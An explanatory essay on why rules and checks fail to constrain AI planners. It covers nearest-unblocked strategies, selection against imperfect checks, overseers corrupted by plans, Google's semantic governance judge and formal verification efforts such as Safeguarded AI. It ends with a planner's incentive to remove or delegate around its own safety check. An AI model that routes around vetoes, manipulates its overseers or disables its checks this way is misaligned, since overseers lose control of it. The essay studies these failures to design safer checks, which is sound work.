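The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps rewinding time until it gets an outcome you specify. The pump doesn't understand English, so you describe the goal as a measurement of your mother's distance from the centre of the building. The further away she gets, the less likely the pump is to rewind. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre.

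If you add a rule against outcomes that scatter the building over a wide area, your mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Further rules could forbid crumbling walls, or waiting until the fire is out and a worker carries out the body, but each rule removes only one bad outcome.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that you foresee your mother dying in the explosion, then forbid the explosion instead of her death. A rule that she must survive would cover the explosion, the window and many other cases. This is a reason to check a plan's outcomes against rules rather than rely on a list of forbidden actions. But a plan could satisfy that rule and still leave her with terrible burns or kill someone else. You would probably let the family dog die to save her, but you would rather save both. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".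 A person has a large but finite number of values, and nobody can know in advance which ones a plan will affect.

The pump also has an emergency "Regret Button", and it avoids almost every outcome in which you press it. In the story, a burning beam kills you before you can reach the button, which satisfies the pump's condition because you never press it. A check that relies on a person to object can fail in the same way. An agent that must stop if the administrator objects could comply by doing the work while she is asleep.

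### What happens to the things left out

Suppose an agent divides 100 hours of staff time a month among new features, backups and security updates, and its goal counts only new features.

| Rules | New features | Backups | Security updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 hours on backups | 80 hours | 20 hours | 0 |
| At least 20 hours on backups and 10 on security | 70 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |

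The agent does the minimum on tasks that have a rule and ignores those that don't. It neglects security updates only because they take time away from features.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, resources are limited and the AI's goal includes only some of the things a person values. They worked out the conditions under which pursuing any such goal indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad.

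The theorem concerns goals, and a rule can limit the loss by setting a minimum. If everything the company valued had an adequate minimum, the goal could stay incomplete without causing a disaster, but listing everything is difficult. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by updating the goal over time. In the example, the company could notice the missing security updates after a month and add the third row's rule, though this would be too late if someone had already broken into its systems.

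### The nearest plan that passes

When rules added one at a time fail, it is typically because the AI switches to a similar plan that they don't forbid. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It switches to cocaine, and they extend the penalty to every drug on the list of prohibited substances. It then plans to research a new drug, to build a separate machine that administers heroin, to pay people to administer it, and to advertise it so that people take it voluntarily. After the programmers block all of these plans, the AI considers altering people's brains to make their own opiates.

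The replacement plans resemble the original because they work for the same reason. Opiates make people feel happy whoever supplies them, so a rule about the supplier doesn't make the plan less attractive. Arbital discusses penalties, but a veto affects the ranking in the same way, by removing one plan so that the next one moves up.

According to Arbital, the problem arises when an AI searches for plans by their results, in a setting too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives, and without an exact definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses is too simple for the problem to arise, because if a rule forbids playing in the centre, no other square works like the centre. Chess is complicated, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it needs no patches. An agent in an office works in a complicated setting and has no exact definition of what people value.

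Here is how the server from the worked example might fare under rules about actions:

| Latest rule | The planner's next plan |
|---|---|
| None | Delete the backups |
| Do not delete backups | Move them to a temporary folder that the system empties every night |
| Do not put backups in temporary folders | Shorten the retention period so that the backup software deletes them |
| Do not change the retention period | Ask an employee to approve the removal of "old duplicates" |

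The rule against unrecoverable loss of customer data forbids all four plans, provided the world model simulates past midnight and predicts what the employee will do. It does not forbid moving the backups to a public server, which loses no data but lets anyone read the files. A rule about outcomes blocks more variants than a rule about actions, but the planner's next plan may cause a kind of harm the rule doesn't cover.

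When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a similar one that barely complies. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an example from software, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which generated strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when a rule change blocked its strategy, Eurisko found a similar one that the new rules allowed.

The article itself raises the question of whether an AI could learn from enough sample patches to infer very different ones, such as "Don't imprison small children", without learning to manipulate the person who supplies them. Another commenter doubts that real patches are as narrow as the ones in these stories, because the people who write them usually know the system well enough to make them fairly general. That is a fair point about a chatbot that overuses a word, but it is less reassuring when the planner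 may think of options that the rule's author has not.

Arbital recommends the reverse approach, in which the AI may use only kinds of plan that people have approved. On the server, that might mean only three tested clean-up procedures. This rules out using the public server even if nobody thought to forbid it. It also wrongly vetoes every good new idea, so it suits routine work better than tasks that people want an AI for because they don't know how to do them. An approved procedure can also do harm in unfamiliar circumstances, for example if the archive's provider empties it every week.

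### A thousand tempting plans

Even a harm that the rules do cover can get through, because the check sometimes misses a violation. Suppose 1,000 plans that break a rule score higher than the best acceptable plan, and the check misses 1% of violations. The planner carries out the highest-scoring plan that passes. On average about 10 of the 1,000 pass, and a single one is enough to beat the acceptable plan. If the errors are independent, the probability that the planner chooses a violation is:

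1 − (1 − miss rate)^(number of higher-scoring violations) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

| Higher-scoring violations | Check misses 1% | Check misses 0.1% | Check misses 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 9.5% |

A check that catches 99% of violations in a test can still fail almost every time in use, because the test measures how often it catches a typical violation, while the planner selects a violation that the check missed. If 1,000 violating plans score higher than any permitted plan, the check can miss only one violation in 100,000 to keep the risk of selecting one at 1%.

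Real errors are rarely independent. If the 1,000 plans are all variants of one trick, the check may recognise all of them or none. If it has a 1% chance of missing the trick, it still misses 1% of violations on average, but the planner chooses a violation only 1% of the time. With 20 different tricks of 50 variants each, and an independent 1% chance of missing each trick, the planner chooses a violation 18% of the time. Correlated errors can also increase the risk. If the check always misses the same ten of the 1,000 plans, its miss rate is also 1%, but the planner chooses a violation every time. A 1% miss rate is therefore compatible with any risk from 1% to 100%, depending on how the errors are correlated.

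Shared errors also recur. If a check misses a trick once, it will probably miss it again, and so will every other copy of the check. Running the check a second time therefore helps only if it can give a different result.

In the first row of the table, the task is to free 90 GB, and deleting temporary files is the best way to do it. No bad plan beats that one, so the quality of the check makes no difference. The danger depends on how many bad plans beat the best good one, which varies by task.

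### Simulated people with a veto

One design replaces the written rules with simulated people to avoid gaps. The AI lists plans, the simulated people examine each one, and the AI carries out the best plan that nobody vetoes. The simulated people would veto a plan to throw your mother out of a window even without a rule against it. A pessimist and an optimist debating this design disagreed about what happens as problems get harder.

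Both accepted that a plan might change the voters themselves. To judge a plan, they have to explore its results, and something in those results could shift their preferences so gradually that they never object. The AI need not intend this, because a plan could have this effect by accident. The pessimist's argument has three assumptions:

1. Changing the voters' judgement in this way is possible.
2. It costs no more than some fixed amount, whatever the problem.
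3. The harder the problem, the more likely it is that a bad plan plus the cost of changing the voters comes out cheaper than the best acceptable plan.

The pessimist concluded that a bad result becomes almost certain as problems get harder. In his example, an easy problem has an acceptable solution that costs 12 and three bad ones that cost 11. A hard problem has an acceptable solution that costs 8,000 and a thousand bad ones that cost between 7,996 and 7,999. Filters developed on easier problems block 300 of these bad solutions but miss the other 700, which are new.

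The optimist agreed that nobody could block every bad plan and thought trying was foolish. Each bad plan the voters see has some small chance of corrupting them, so the total risk is roughly that chance multiplied by the number of bad plans they see before reaching an acceptable one. Simple automatic filters, such as "the voters reject plans that involve human extinction" or "wires in their brains", could reduce this risk by discarding most bad plans before the voters see them. Unlike the voters, a simple filter has no preferences that a plan could change. The system could learn its filters on easy problems, and the voters could check themselves for damage after each plan. People would need the system only until it helped them build something safer.

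The pessimist's argument depends mostly on his third assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, and only made-up numbers support it. In his example, the least demanding bad plan saves 1 unit on the easy problem and 4 on the hard one, so changing the voters would be worthwhile only if it took less than 4 units. The growing number of bad plans is the stronger part of the argument, because it doesn't require the AI to devote any resources to manipulation.

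The optimist's calculation assumes that filtering doesn't change the average risk per plan. If each of the 700 plans has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting the voters, the total risk is 6.8%, and a filter that removes nine-tenths of the plans reduces it to 0.7%. But a filter removes the obvious cases first, so the plans it leaves may be more likely to mislead the voters. If the remaining 70 are ten times as likely to do so, the total risk is still 6.8%.

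Neither side knew how fast the list of bad plans grows, which the optimist acknowledged and called for experiments to find out. The pessimist showed one way the design could fail, but not that it must. The optimist has the better case for an agent that considers a handful of options, since the list is short. When a planner searches through millions, judging a filter requires evidence about the plans it lets through, and the share it removes is a poor substitute.

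### Models that understand unwritten rules

A check can use a short rule in plain language because today's language models can fill in the rest. A model asked for a cake recipe will suggest flour and eggs, and one asked how to get an elderly woman out of a burning building will not propose blowing up the gas main. The older arguments, by contrast, describe machines without common sense. *Value is complex and fragile* uses the example of baking a cake, where a mind very unlike ours would need an endless list of things not to use, such as squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

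Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024 to reject the idea that such models refute it. He writes that the essay is about how much information human values contain, and was never about what an AI could understand or predict. That amount matters for what someone has to get a superintelligent AI to want. An AI could understand that you want your mother alive and still act on a different goal.

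A planner may not need to share our values if a separate model with a veto understands them and has the knowledge and judgement to recognise bad plans. This answers part of the old argument as it applies to rules, because with language models nobody has to write down all of morality. It doesn't solve the selection problem, because the model must judge correctly even the plans that a planner's search has singled out. The model must also resist persuasion, including by text that the planner wrote.

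People also disagree about whether anyone will build planners of the dangerous kind. A commenter on Arbital's article, addressed there as Paul, calls it "totally doomed" to maximise a goal and patch the bad solutions one by one, and therefore expects sensible developers to build something else. The reply is that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options, whatever their designers call it. Language-model agents resemble such maximisers in that they pursue tasks people set, but nobody has written their goals as a formula, and most consider few options.

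The 2026 results for SafePred and Vanguard suggest that models apply written rules well but make too many errors to be reliable over a long search. Even when given the true future, Vanguard let through harmful outcomes in 5.3% of cases. At a 5% miss rate, a planner that found just ten high-scoring violations would have a 40% chance of choosing one.

An alternative is to translate the rules into a formal language. "Refunds of at most $80" becomes "amount ≤ 80", which ordinary code can check with the same result every time. "A reasonable refund" can't be translated until someone chooses a number. If the translation is wrong, the code will apply the wrong rule every time. SafePred and the most prominent commercial product of this type both keep their rules as text.

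### Google's semantic governance policies

Google released semantic governance policies in preview on 20 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*. A company writes rules in plain English, and a language model decides whether each action an agent proposes follows them. Google Cloud's *Overview* states that the system evaluates a rule as written and does not translate it into a policy language.

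The check works on tool calls, the requests by which an agent's model sends an email, issues a refund or changes a database:

1. A gateway between the agent and its model intercepts the proposed call.
2. The judging model receives the call, the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of available tools and the company's rules.
3. It decides whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
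4. If the call fails either test, the system removes it and sends the agent a denial with the reason.

The first test addresses gaps in the rules. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a user asks for a summary of a calendar and the agent's model proposes sending an email. The test can catch this without a rule against it, because the user didn't ask for an email. It is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules. The user's request becomes a kind of list of approved actions, which closes many gaps, but a broad request, such as "Process what you can" in another example, still permits a great deal.

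Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes a finance agent whose rule allows unreleased quarterly results to be sent only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. It also denies a deletion prompted by hidden text in a planning document. The quoted phrase rules out three excuses, like the patches on the Outcome Pump. The rule still would not prevent a leak if a colleague's company address automatically forwards mail to a private account, since nothing in the conversation would reveal the forwarding.

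The wording of a rule still matters a great deal, as Google Cloud's advice on writing rules shows. Google warns that "reasonable" and "too expensive" work less well than hard numbers, and recommends limits such as 72 hours of server time or $50 of credit per interaction. It gives "Don't give money back to angry shoppers outside of regular business hours" as a bad rule, because the tool's parameter is called a refund, "angry" is subjective and the hours have no time zone. A person would probably understand that giving money back means a refund. A programmer could also have written many of the recommended rules as code, so the model's grasp of ordinary language adds least to the rules that Google expects to work best.

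Another example has a gap that Google Cloud does not point out. The rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The judge first denies a $50,000 campaign because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that a vice president has approved the budget, and the judge allows the campaign without checking whether the vice president did so. A user could therefore get a campaign allowed by falsely claiming approval. A stricter rule could require a record from an approval system, but the rule's author has to think of that requirement first.

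The system reads the proposed call and the conversation but does not simulate what the call would do. A company therefore has to put the facts a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, into the agent's instructions, as Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat explains in a statement that Pogorelec quotes. At PocketOS, the command did not show that the volume held live data. The test of the user's intent might have blocked the deletion because nobody had asked for it, or allowed it as part of fixing the credentials.

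Sehrawat also warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and that the policies should be used alongside other controls. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode that records verdicts without blocking anything, so that a company can find false vetoes before turning on the check. The check does not work on streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece. Google's documentation gives no accuracy figures, but Faisal reports that Google plans to publish a test on AgentDojo.

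### Searching less

Another remedy is to leave the rules as they are and make the planner search less hard. The Outcome Pump shows why this can work. The final probability of each outcome is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the pump does not rewind. Suppose firefighters would ordinarily rescue your mother 10% of the time, and the building would explode one time in a million:

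| Outcome | Ordinary probability | Mild setting: chance of no rewind | Mild setting: final probability | Extreme setting: chance of no rewind | Extreme setting: final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 90% | 0.01% | 8% | 1 in a trillion | Almost 0% |
| Firefighters rescue her | 10% | 1% | 92% | 1 in a million | 9% |
| The explosion throws her out | 1 in a million | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 91% |

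Both settings give the most weight to the explosion, because it takes her furthest from the centre. In the mild setting, this extra weight is too small to make up for explosions being far rarer than rescues. The incomplete goal is therefore fairly safe under weak optimisation, but strong optimisation makes it deadly.

A quantilizer picks a plan at random from, say, the best 1% of the plans that people would ordinarily make, rather than picking the best plan it can find. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most one in 10,000, even if every catastrophic plan falls within that best 1%. If a check also catches 99% of catastrophic plans, that limit drops to about one in a million. Picking from the best 0.01% would raise both limits a hundredfold, and always picking the best plan would remove them.

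The bound applies to each choice, so the risk adds up over many choices. It also requires a supply of ordinary plans that are mostly harmless and include at least some that solve the problem. If only one ordinary plan in 100,000 would work, a choice from the best 1% will nearly always fail.

Language-model agents already search little, usually proposing only one or a few actions, and their training on human text makes most proposals resemble what a person might do. Suppose a tenth of an agent's proposals are tempting violations and the check independently misses 1% of them. The chance that at least one violation gets through is 0.3% with three proposals and 63% with 1,000. Each veto leads to another proposal, so a limit on the number of rounds, like SafePred's, also limits the search. When the agent reaches that limit, it should stop or ask a person.

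Limiting how many plans an AI considers doesn't help when the first plan is harmful. The agent at PocketOS did not need to compare thousands of plans to settle on deleting the volume. The limit also doesn't restrict the search that happens during training. If developers reward a planner for proposing plans that pass the check, it may learn which kinds of harm the check tends to overlook, and then need only one proposal to get past it.

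## Proving that the check works

Testing can't rule out that a harmful plan will get past the check, because some plans always remain untested. A mathematical proof can cover every case, even if there are infinitely many. But "the check works" combines three claims, and a proof alone can establish only one of them.

| Claim | Example from the server | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The program applies the rules correctly | It vetoes every action with a predicted risk of data loss above 1% | Proof |
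| The world model matches the world | Moving files to the archive really does lose data about once in 500 times | Observation and experiment |
| The rules say what people mean | "No unrecoverable loss of customer data" covers everything the company wants to prevent | The judgement of the people affected |

Whether a program obeys a formal rule is a question of logic, because both are exact. But the archive is a physical system, so only experience can show how often it fails. Mathematics can be used to work out what follows if the archive fails at most once in 500 moves. A proof can also reveal that two rules contradict each other, but it can't reveal that the company forgot to mention outages.

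### A verified consequence engine

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to the Bristol robots' consequence engine. A model checker works through every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. Their tool, AJPF, needs Java programs, and the robot's engine was in Python, so they rewrote the engine and placed it in a simplified world:

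- The arena is a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two "humans" start in a column along one side.
- The robot can reach any square in a single step, moving in a straight line.
- At each step, each "human" has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.
- The engine keeps the actions that are safest for the humans and, among those, the ones that are safest for the robot. The robot then takes the remaining action that ends closest to its goal.

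They used a second model checker, PRISM, to calculate probabilities.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its goal | Proved |
| No human ever falls into the hole | Not proved, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human |
| If the robot detects that a human is in danger and has a safe path to her, she never falls in | Proved for both humans |
| Probability that human 1 falls in | 0% |
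| Probability that human 2 falls in | 71.875% |

The last figure is high because the robot can't detect any danger until a human has moved, so it starts by going to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. The hole is then between the robot and human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that choosing at random among equally close squares would have changed the result.

The proof shows that at least one human always survives in the grid world. The real robot often saved neither human because it kept turning from one to the other. The proof is valid, but its model leaves out this behaviour because the robot in the grid reaches any square in one step and so can't turn back halfway.

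Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without any world at all. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 in total, and AJPF went through them all. One of the properties it proved was:

if the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ puts a human in the hole, then it predicts the same for a₂, a₃ and a₄

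This proof makes no assumptions about the world, so it holds however bad the simulator is. For the same reason, it can't guarantee that the robot will save anyone. It also shows that the engine follows its priorities, but not that those priorities are good. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express exceptions to these priorities, such as letting the robot avoid its own destruction by coming too close to a human. The engine also can't recognise an action that leaves only bad options for the next step.

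Another problem was that the proof covered a rewritten copy of the engine, which might differ from the original. Bremner and colleagues reduced this problem for the NAO robots by writing the decision rules in a form that software can translate automatically for AJPF. They then proved three properties based on Asimov's laws. One is that the robot never selects a plan if another would keep the human significantly safer.

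| Plans to choose from | Assumption about comparisons | States to check | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" means that if plan A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C. Without this assumption, the model checker also has to cover cases like rock, paper, scissors, in which every plan loses to another and the robot chooses none. Even with the assumption, adding a third plan multiplied the number of states by about 1,400. The assumption also needs justification. Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof and suggest monitoring the running robot for violations of such assumptions.

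In Bremner and colleagues' laboratory tests, the simulator misjudged walking times, so the robot met the "human" from the side instead of head-on. It still stopped the "human" in time because it kept replanning. The proofs didn't cover the simulator's errors, only how the robot chooses between plans once it has the predictions. The researchers write that nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but it is possible to show that it acts "for the right reasons".

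### Why no check can be right about every program

A robot with three plans is a small system, but an agent on a computer can propose running any script, and there are questions about scripts that no general method can answer. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

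Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can always decide correctly whether a given program has such a property. The theorem covers, for example, whether a program ever prints a password. It doesn't cover whether a program is longer than 100 lines, because that depends only on the program's text.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm:

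1. Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, a program that always finishes and always determines correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops. It therefore harms humans if T stops on I, and otherwise does not.
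4. Running the harm checker on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops on I.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. A perfect harm checker therefore can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that any superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than any human, can run any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every such machine. The research organisation behind the study announced the result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

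Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a machine when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. Rice's theorem rules out a check that does both for every program, but it still allows one that vetoes whatever it can't prove safe. If its world model and rules are right, such a check never misses a violation, though it also vetoes some safe actions.

| Script | Can the check prove it safe? | Result |
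|---|---|---|
| Delete the files in the temporary folder, then stop | Yes | Allow |
| Delete the backups | No | Veto |
| Search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture, and delete the backups if one turns up | Only with a proof of the conjecture | Veto |

If the conjecture is true, the last veto is false. The check must make infinitely many such false vetoes. If it made finitely many, a programmer could list them all as exceptions, and the check would be right about every program, which is impossible.

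The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge disputed the popular reading of the paper in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), explaining that engineers need to predict particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

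Alfonseca and colleagues also consider restricted programs, but argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so limited. That may be true of the planner, but the check only has to judge the plan. A vaccination schedule, for example, is a finite list of places, dates and doses, even if nobody can analyse the program that produced it.

A horizon also avoids the theorem, which depends on programs that may run forever. A check can find out whether a script deletes the backups within its first million steps by running those steps in an isolated copy of the system. This may still take too much computation, as with the robot's third plan, and the copy may not behave like the real system.

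### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues build their framework around these separate claims, with a world model, a specification and a verifier. They rank each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the rule holds in every possible world |
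| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want in any situation |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: testing that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

By these definitions, SafePred has a level 1 world model and a level 2 specification, and the evidence for it comes from level 2 tests. Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The shield for the water tank has a level 3 specification and a level 9 proof. A proof at that level sets a firm limit on the chance of failure, but it may be long.

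A proof about a model can still give a limit for the real world if someone knows how often the model is wrong. Suppose the proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then:

P(the system obeys the rule in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee weakens with every step, just as predictions become less accurate over a long simulation. For a 99% guarantee over 100 steps, the model may be wrong only about once in 10,000 steps. The proof doesn't establish this error rate, ε, which has to come from data or from a method such as the Bayesian bounds.

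People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do and proving that the rule holds for each of them, without estimating how likely each one is. This avoids predicting human behaviour but can cause many false vetoes. For example, if the model allows for an employee forwarding any email to the whole world, the check can't approve an email that contains customer data.

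Since the model may be wrong, the framework also includes a monitor that checks for signs of modeling errors while the system runs. If the monitor finds any, a simpler backup system takes over. A developer can also limit how long a proof remains valid, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe state. A shorter period is easier to model.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. By their figures, about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This shows the value of a good model. Unlike steel and gravity, however, a planner might search for weak points in a design.

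### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out to turn this approach into working technology. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep another AI within agreed limits. Existing AI models would do much of the work:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, along with safety rules that people can audit.
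2. Developers train an AI controller for the grid in a way that makes it easier to verify.
3. AI models search for a proof that the controller keeps the risk of breaking the rules below a set limit.
4. A separate program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The controller goes into use only if the proof passes.

Like a shield, this gatekeeper would do most of its work before the controller first acts. The programme's three parts covered modelling tools, machine learning and applications.

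The plan also had a political aim. Dalrymple argued that governments and companies would be more willing to restrict powerful AI to such systems if the wait was short enough and the cost low enough. In his simplified model, cooperation required that the technology take less than 15 years to make the world safe from rogue AI and provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

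In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning project shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably gain the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. He would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA expanded the work on tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

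The revised thesis of May 2026 confirms this change. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because much of what the world model must describe is other software, which follows exact rules. An earlier US military research programme showed that the approach can work. Ammann reports that its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, such as a helicopter that can carry people. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical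 properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about the real world are mostly unachievable. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of rules that a proof could use. Even if they did, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Dickson writes that engineers who build real systems have understood these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

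Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Scientists don't know what all human DNA does, so some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

This objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Dalrymple and colleagues give two examples about machines that make DNA. One is a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This only requires checking each order against a list, although a slightly altered pathogen might not match anything on it. The other is an AI that can verify that any sequence's risk of having harmful uses is below a limit. This requires a model of how molecules cause disease, which is the kind of knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

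Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and offer three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that weaker knowledge leads to a weaker guarantee.
- If an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them openly.

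The reply about dangerous plans is the least convincing. An AI might need to predict only one route to its goal, and could correct its course along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every route. The other two replies are sound, but neither shows that the guarantee would be strong enough to be useful.

A commenter on Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* raises the related problem that the real world has too many states to check one by one, so the verifier must group similar states together and lose precision. The reply is that the limit on risk can still be correct, though it may be too loose to justify using the system. Suppose an action's true risk is 0.5% and the threshold is 1%. If the verifier treats every state in a group as if it were the worst one, it might only be able to prove that the risk is at most 8%, and the check would veto the action. The lost precision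 leads to a false veto rather than an accident.

### When proofs become cheap

Proving software correct has been slow, expert work, and it became much harder as programs grew. AI can now do more of this work, and nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking.

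This makes it easier to establish that the program is correct, but not that the world model and the rules are correct. Suppose a company is 90% confident that the program applies the rules correctly, 90% confident in the world model and 90% confident in the rules. If the three are independent, it can be 73% confident in the whole check. A proof that removes all doubt about the program raises this only to 81%. To reach 99%, the company would then need to be about 99.5% confident in each of the other two. Ammann writes that as proofs become more plentiful, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

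A valid proof can be worthless if the world model is wrong. Suppose the rule is "if the register lists a file as customer data, the script does not delete it". If the AI is also allowed to write the world model, it could write one in which the register is empty. Every script then obeys the rule, including one that deletes everything, and the proof checker correctly accepts the proof. Only someone who reads the model would notice the problem.

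Dalrymple therefore wants people to audit the model and the rules while machines check the plans. This relies on requirements being much simpler than the plans that satisfy them, which is often true in engineering. For example, the requirement that a bridge carry 40 tonnes fits in one short sentence, while the bridge's design fills many pages. Ammann's programme is developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases where the rules give the wrong result.

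Some harms are hard to describe even with such tools. Another commenter on Dalrymple's list asks how a formal rule could forbid an AI from driving people mad with propaganda, since the rule would have to distinguish manipulation from legitimate argument. Dalrymple answers that the AI should avoid changing the course of events more than necessary and should have no detailed model of how people respond to language. The commenter then asks how to measure such changes when everything the AI does has some effect on the future. Impact measures have the same problem, and a proof can't solve it, because someone has to decide which changes matter before anything can be proved.

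A proof also covers only one version of a program. Ammann notes that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in use. This is harder to establish when an AI can change its own code, because each new version needs a new proof.

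## Keeping the check when the system rewrites itself

An AI that can edit its own code may be able to edit the check. The check treats such an edit as another candidate action, but the outcome depends mostly on what the edited system does afterwards. The world model therefore has to predict the behaviour of another agent, which may be more capable than the current one.

### What removing the check is worth

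In the server example, removing the check would let the planner free 800 GB by deleting the backups, instead of 300 GB by archiving old files. Its goal doesn't mention customer data, so if it considers removing the check, it will rank that option above every action the check allows.

A penalty in the goal takes away the planner's incentive to remove the check only when the penalty would prevent the deletion by itself. With the earlier penalty of 20,000 GB for certain loss of customer data, the planner would choose the archive with or without the check, so it gains nothing by removing the check. But if the backups take up 8,000 GB, deleting them outscores the archive by 6,740 despite the penalty, so removing the check would raise the planner's score by that amount.

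### When the veto stops the removal

The ordinary rule against losing customer data can be enough to protect the check. Suppose the world model predicts that the planner would delete the backups as soon as the check was gone. The deletion carries a 5% risk of permanent loss, so removing the check carries that risk too, and a check with a 1% threshold vetoes it. Small changes to the case reverse the result:

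| Case | Predicted risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation runs until the next full backup | 5% | Veto |
| The simulation covers one minute, and the planner deletes the backups an hour later | 0% | Allow |
| The world model gives the successor only a 10% chance of deleting the backups | 0.5% | Allow |
| The rule is "this agent does not delete backups", and the planner gives the job to another program | 0% | Allow |
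| The rule is "no unrecoverable loss of customer data", and the planner gives the job to another program | 5% | Veto |

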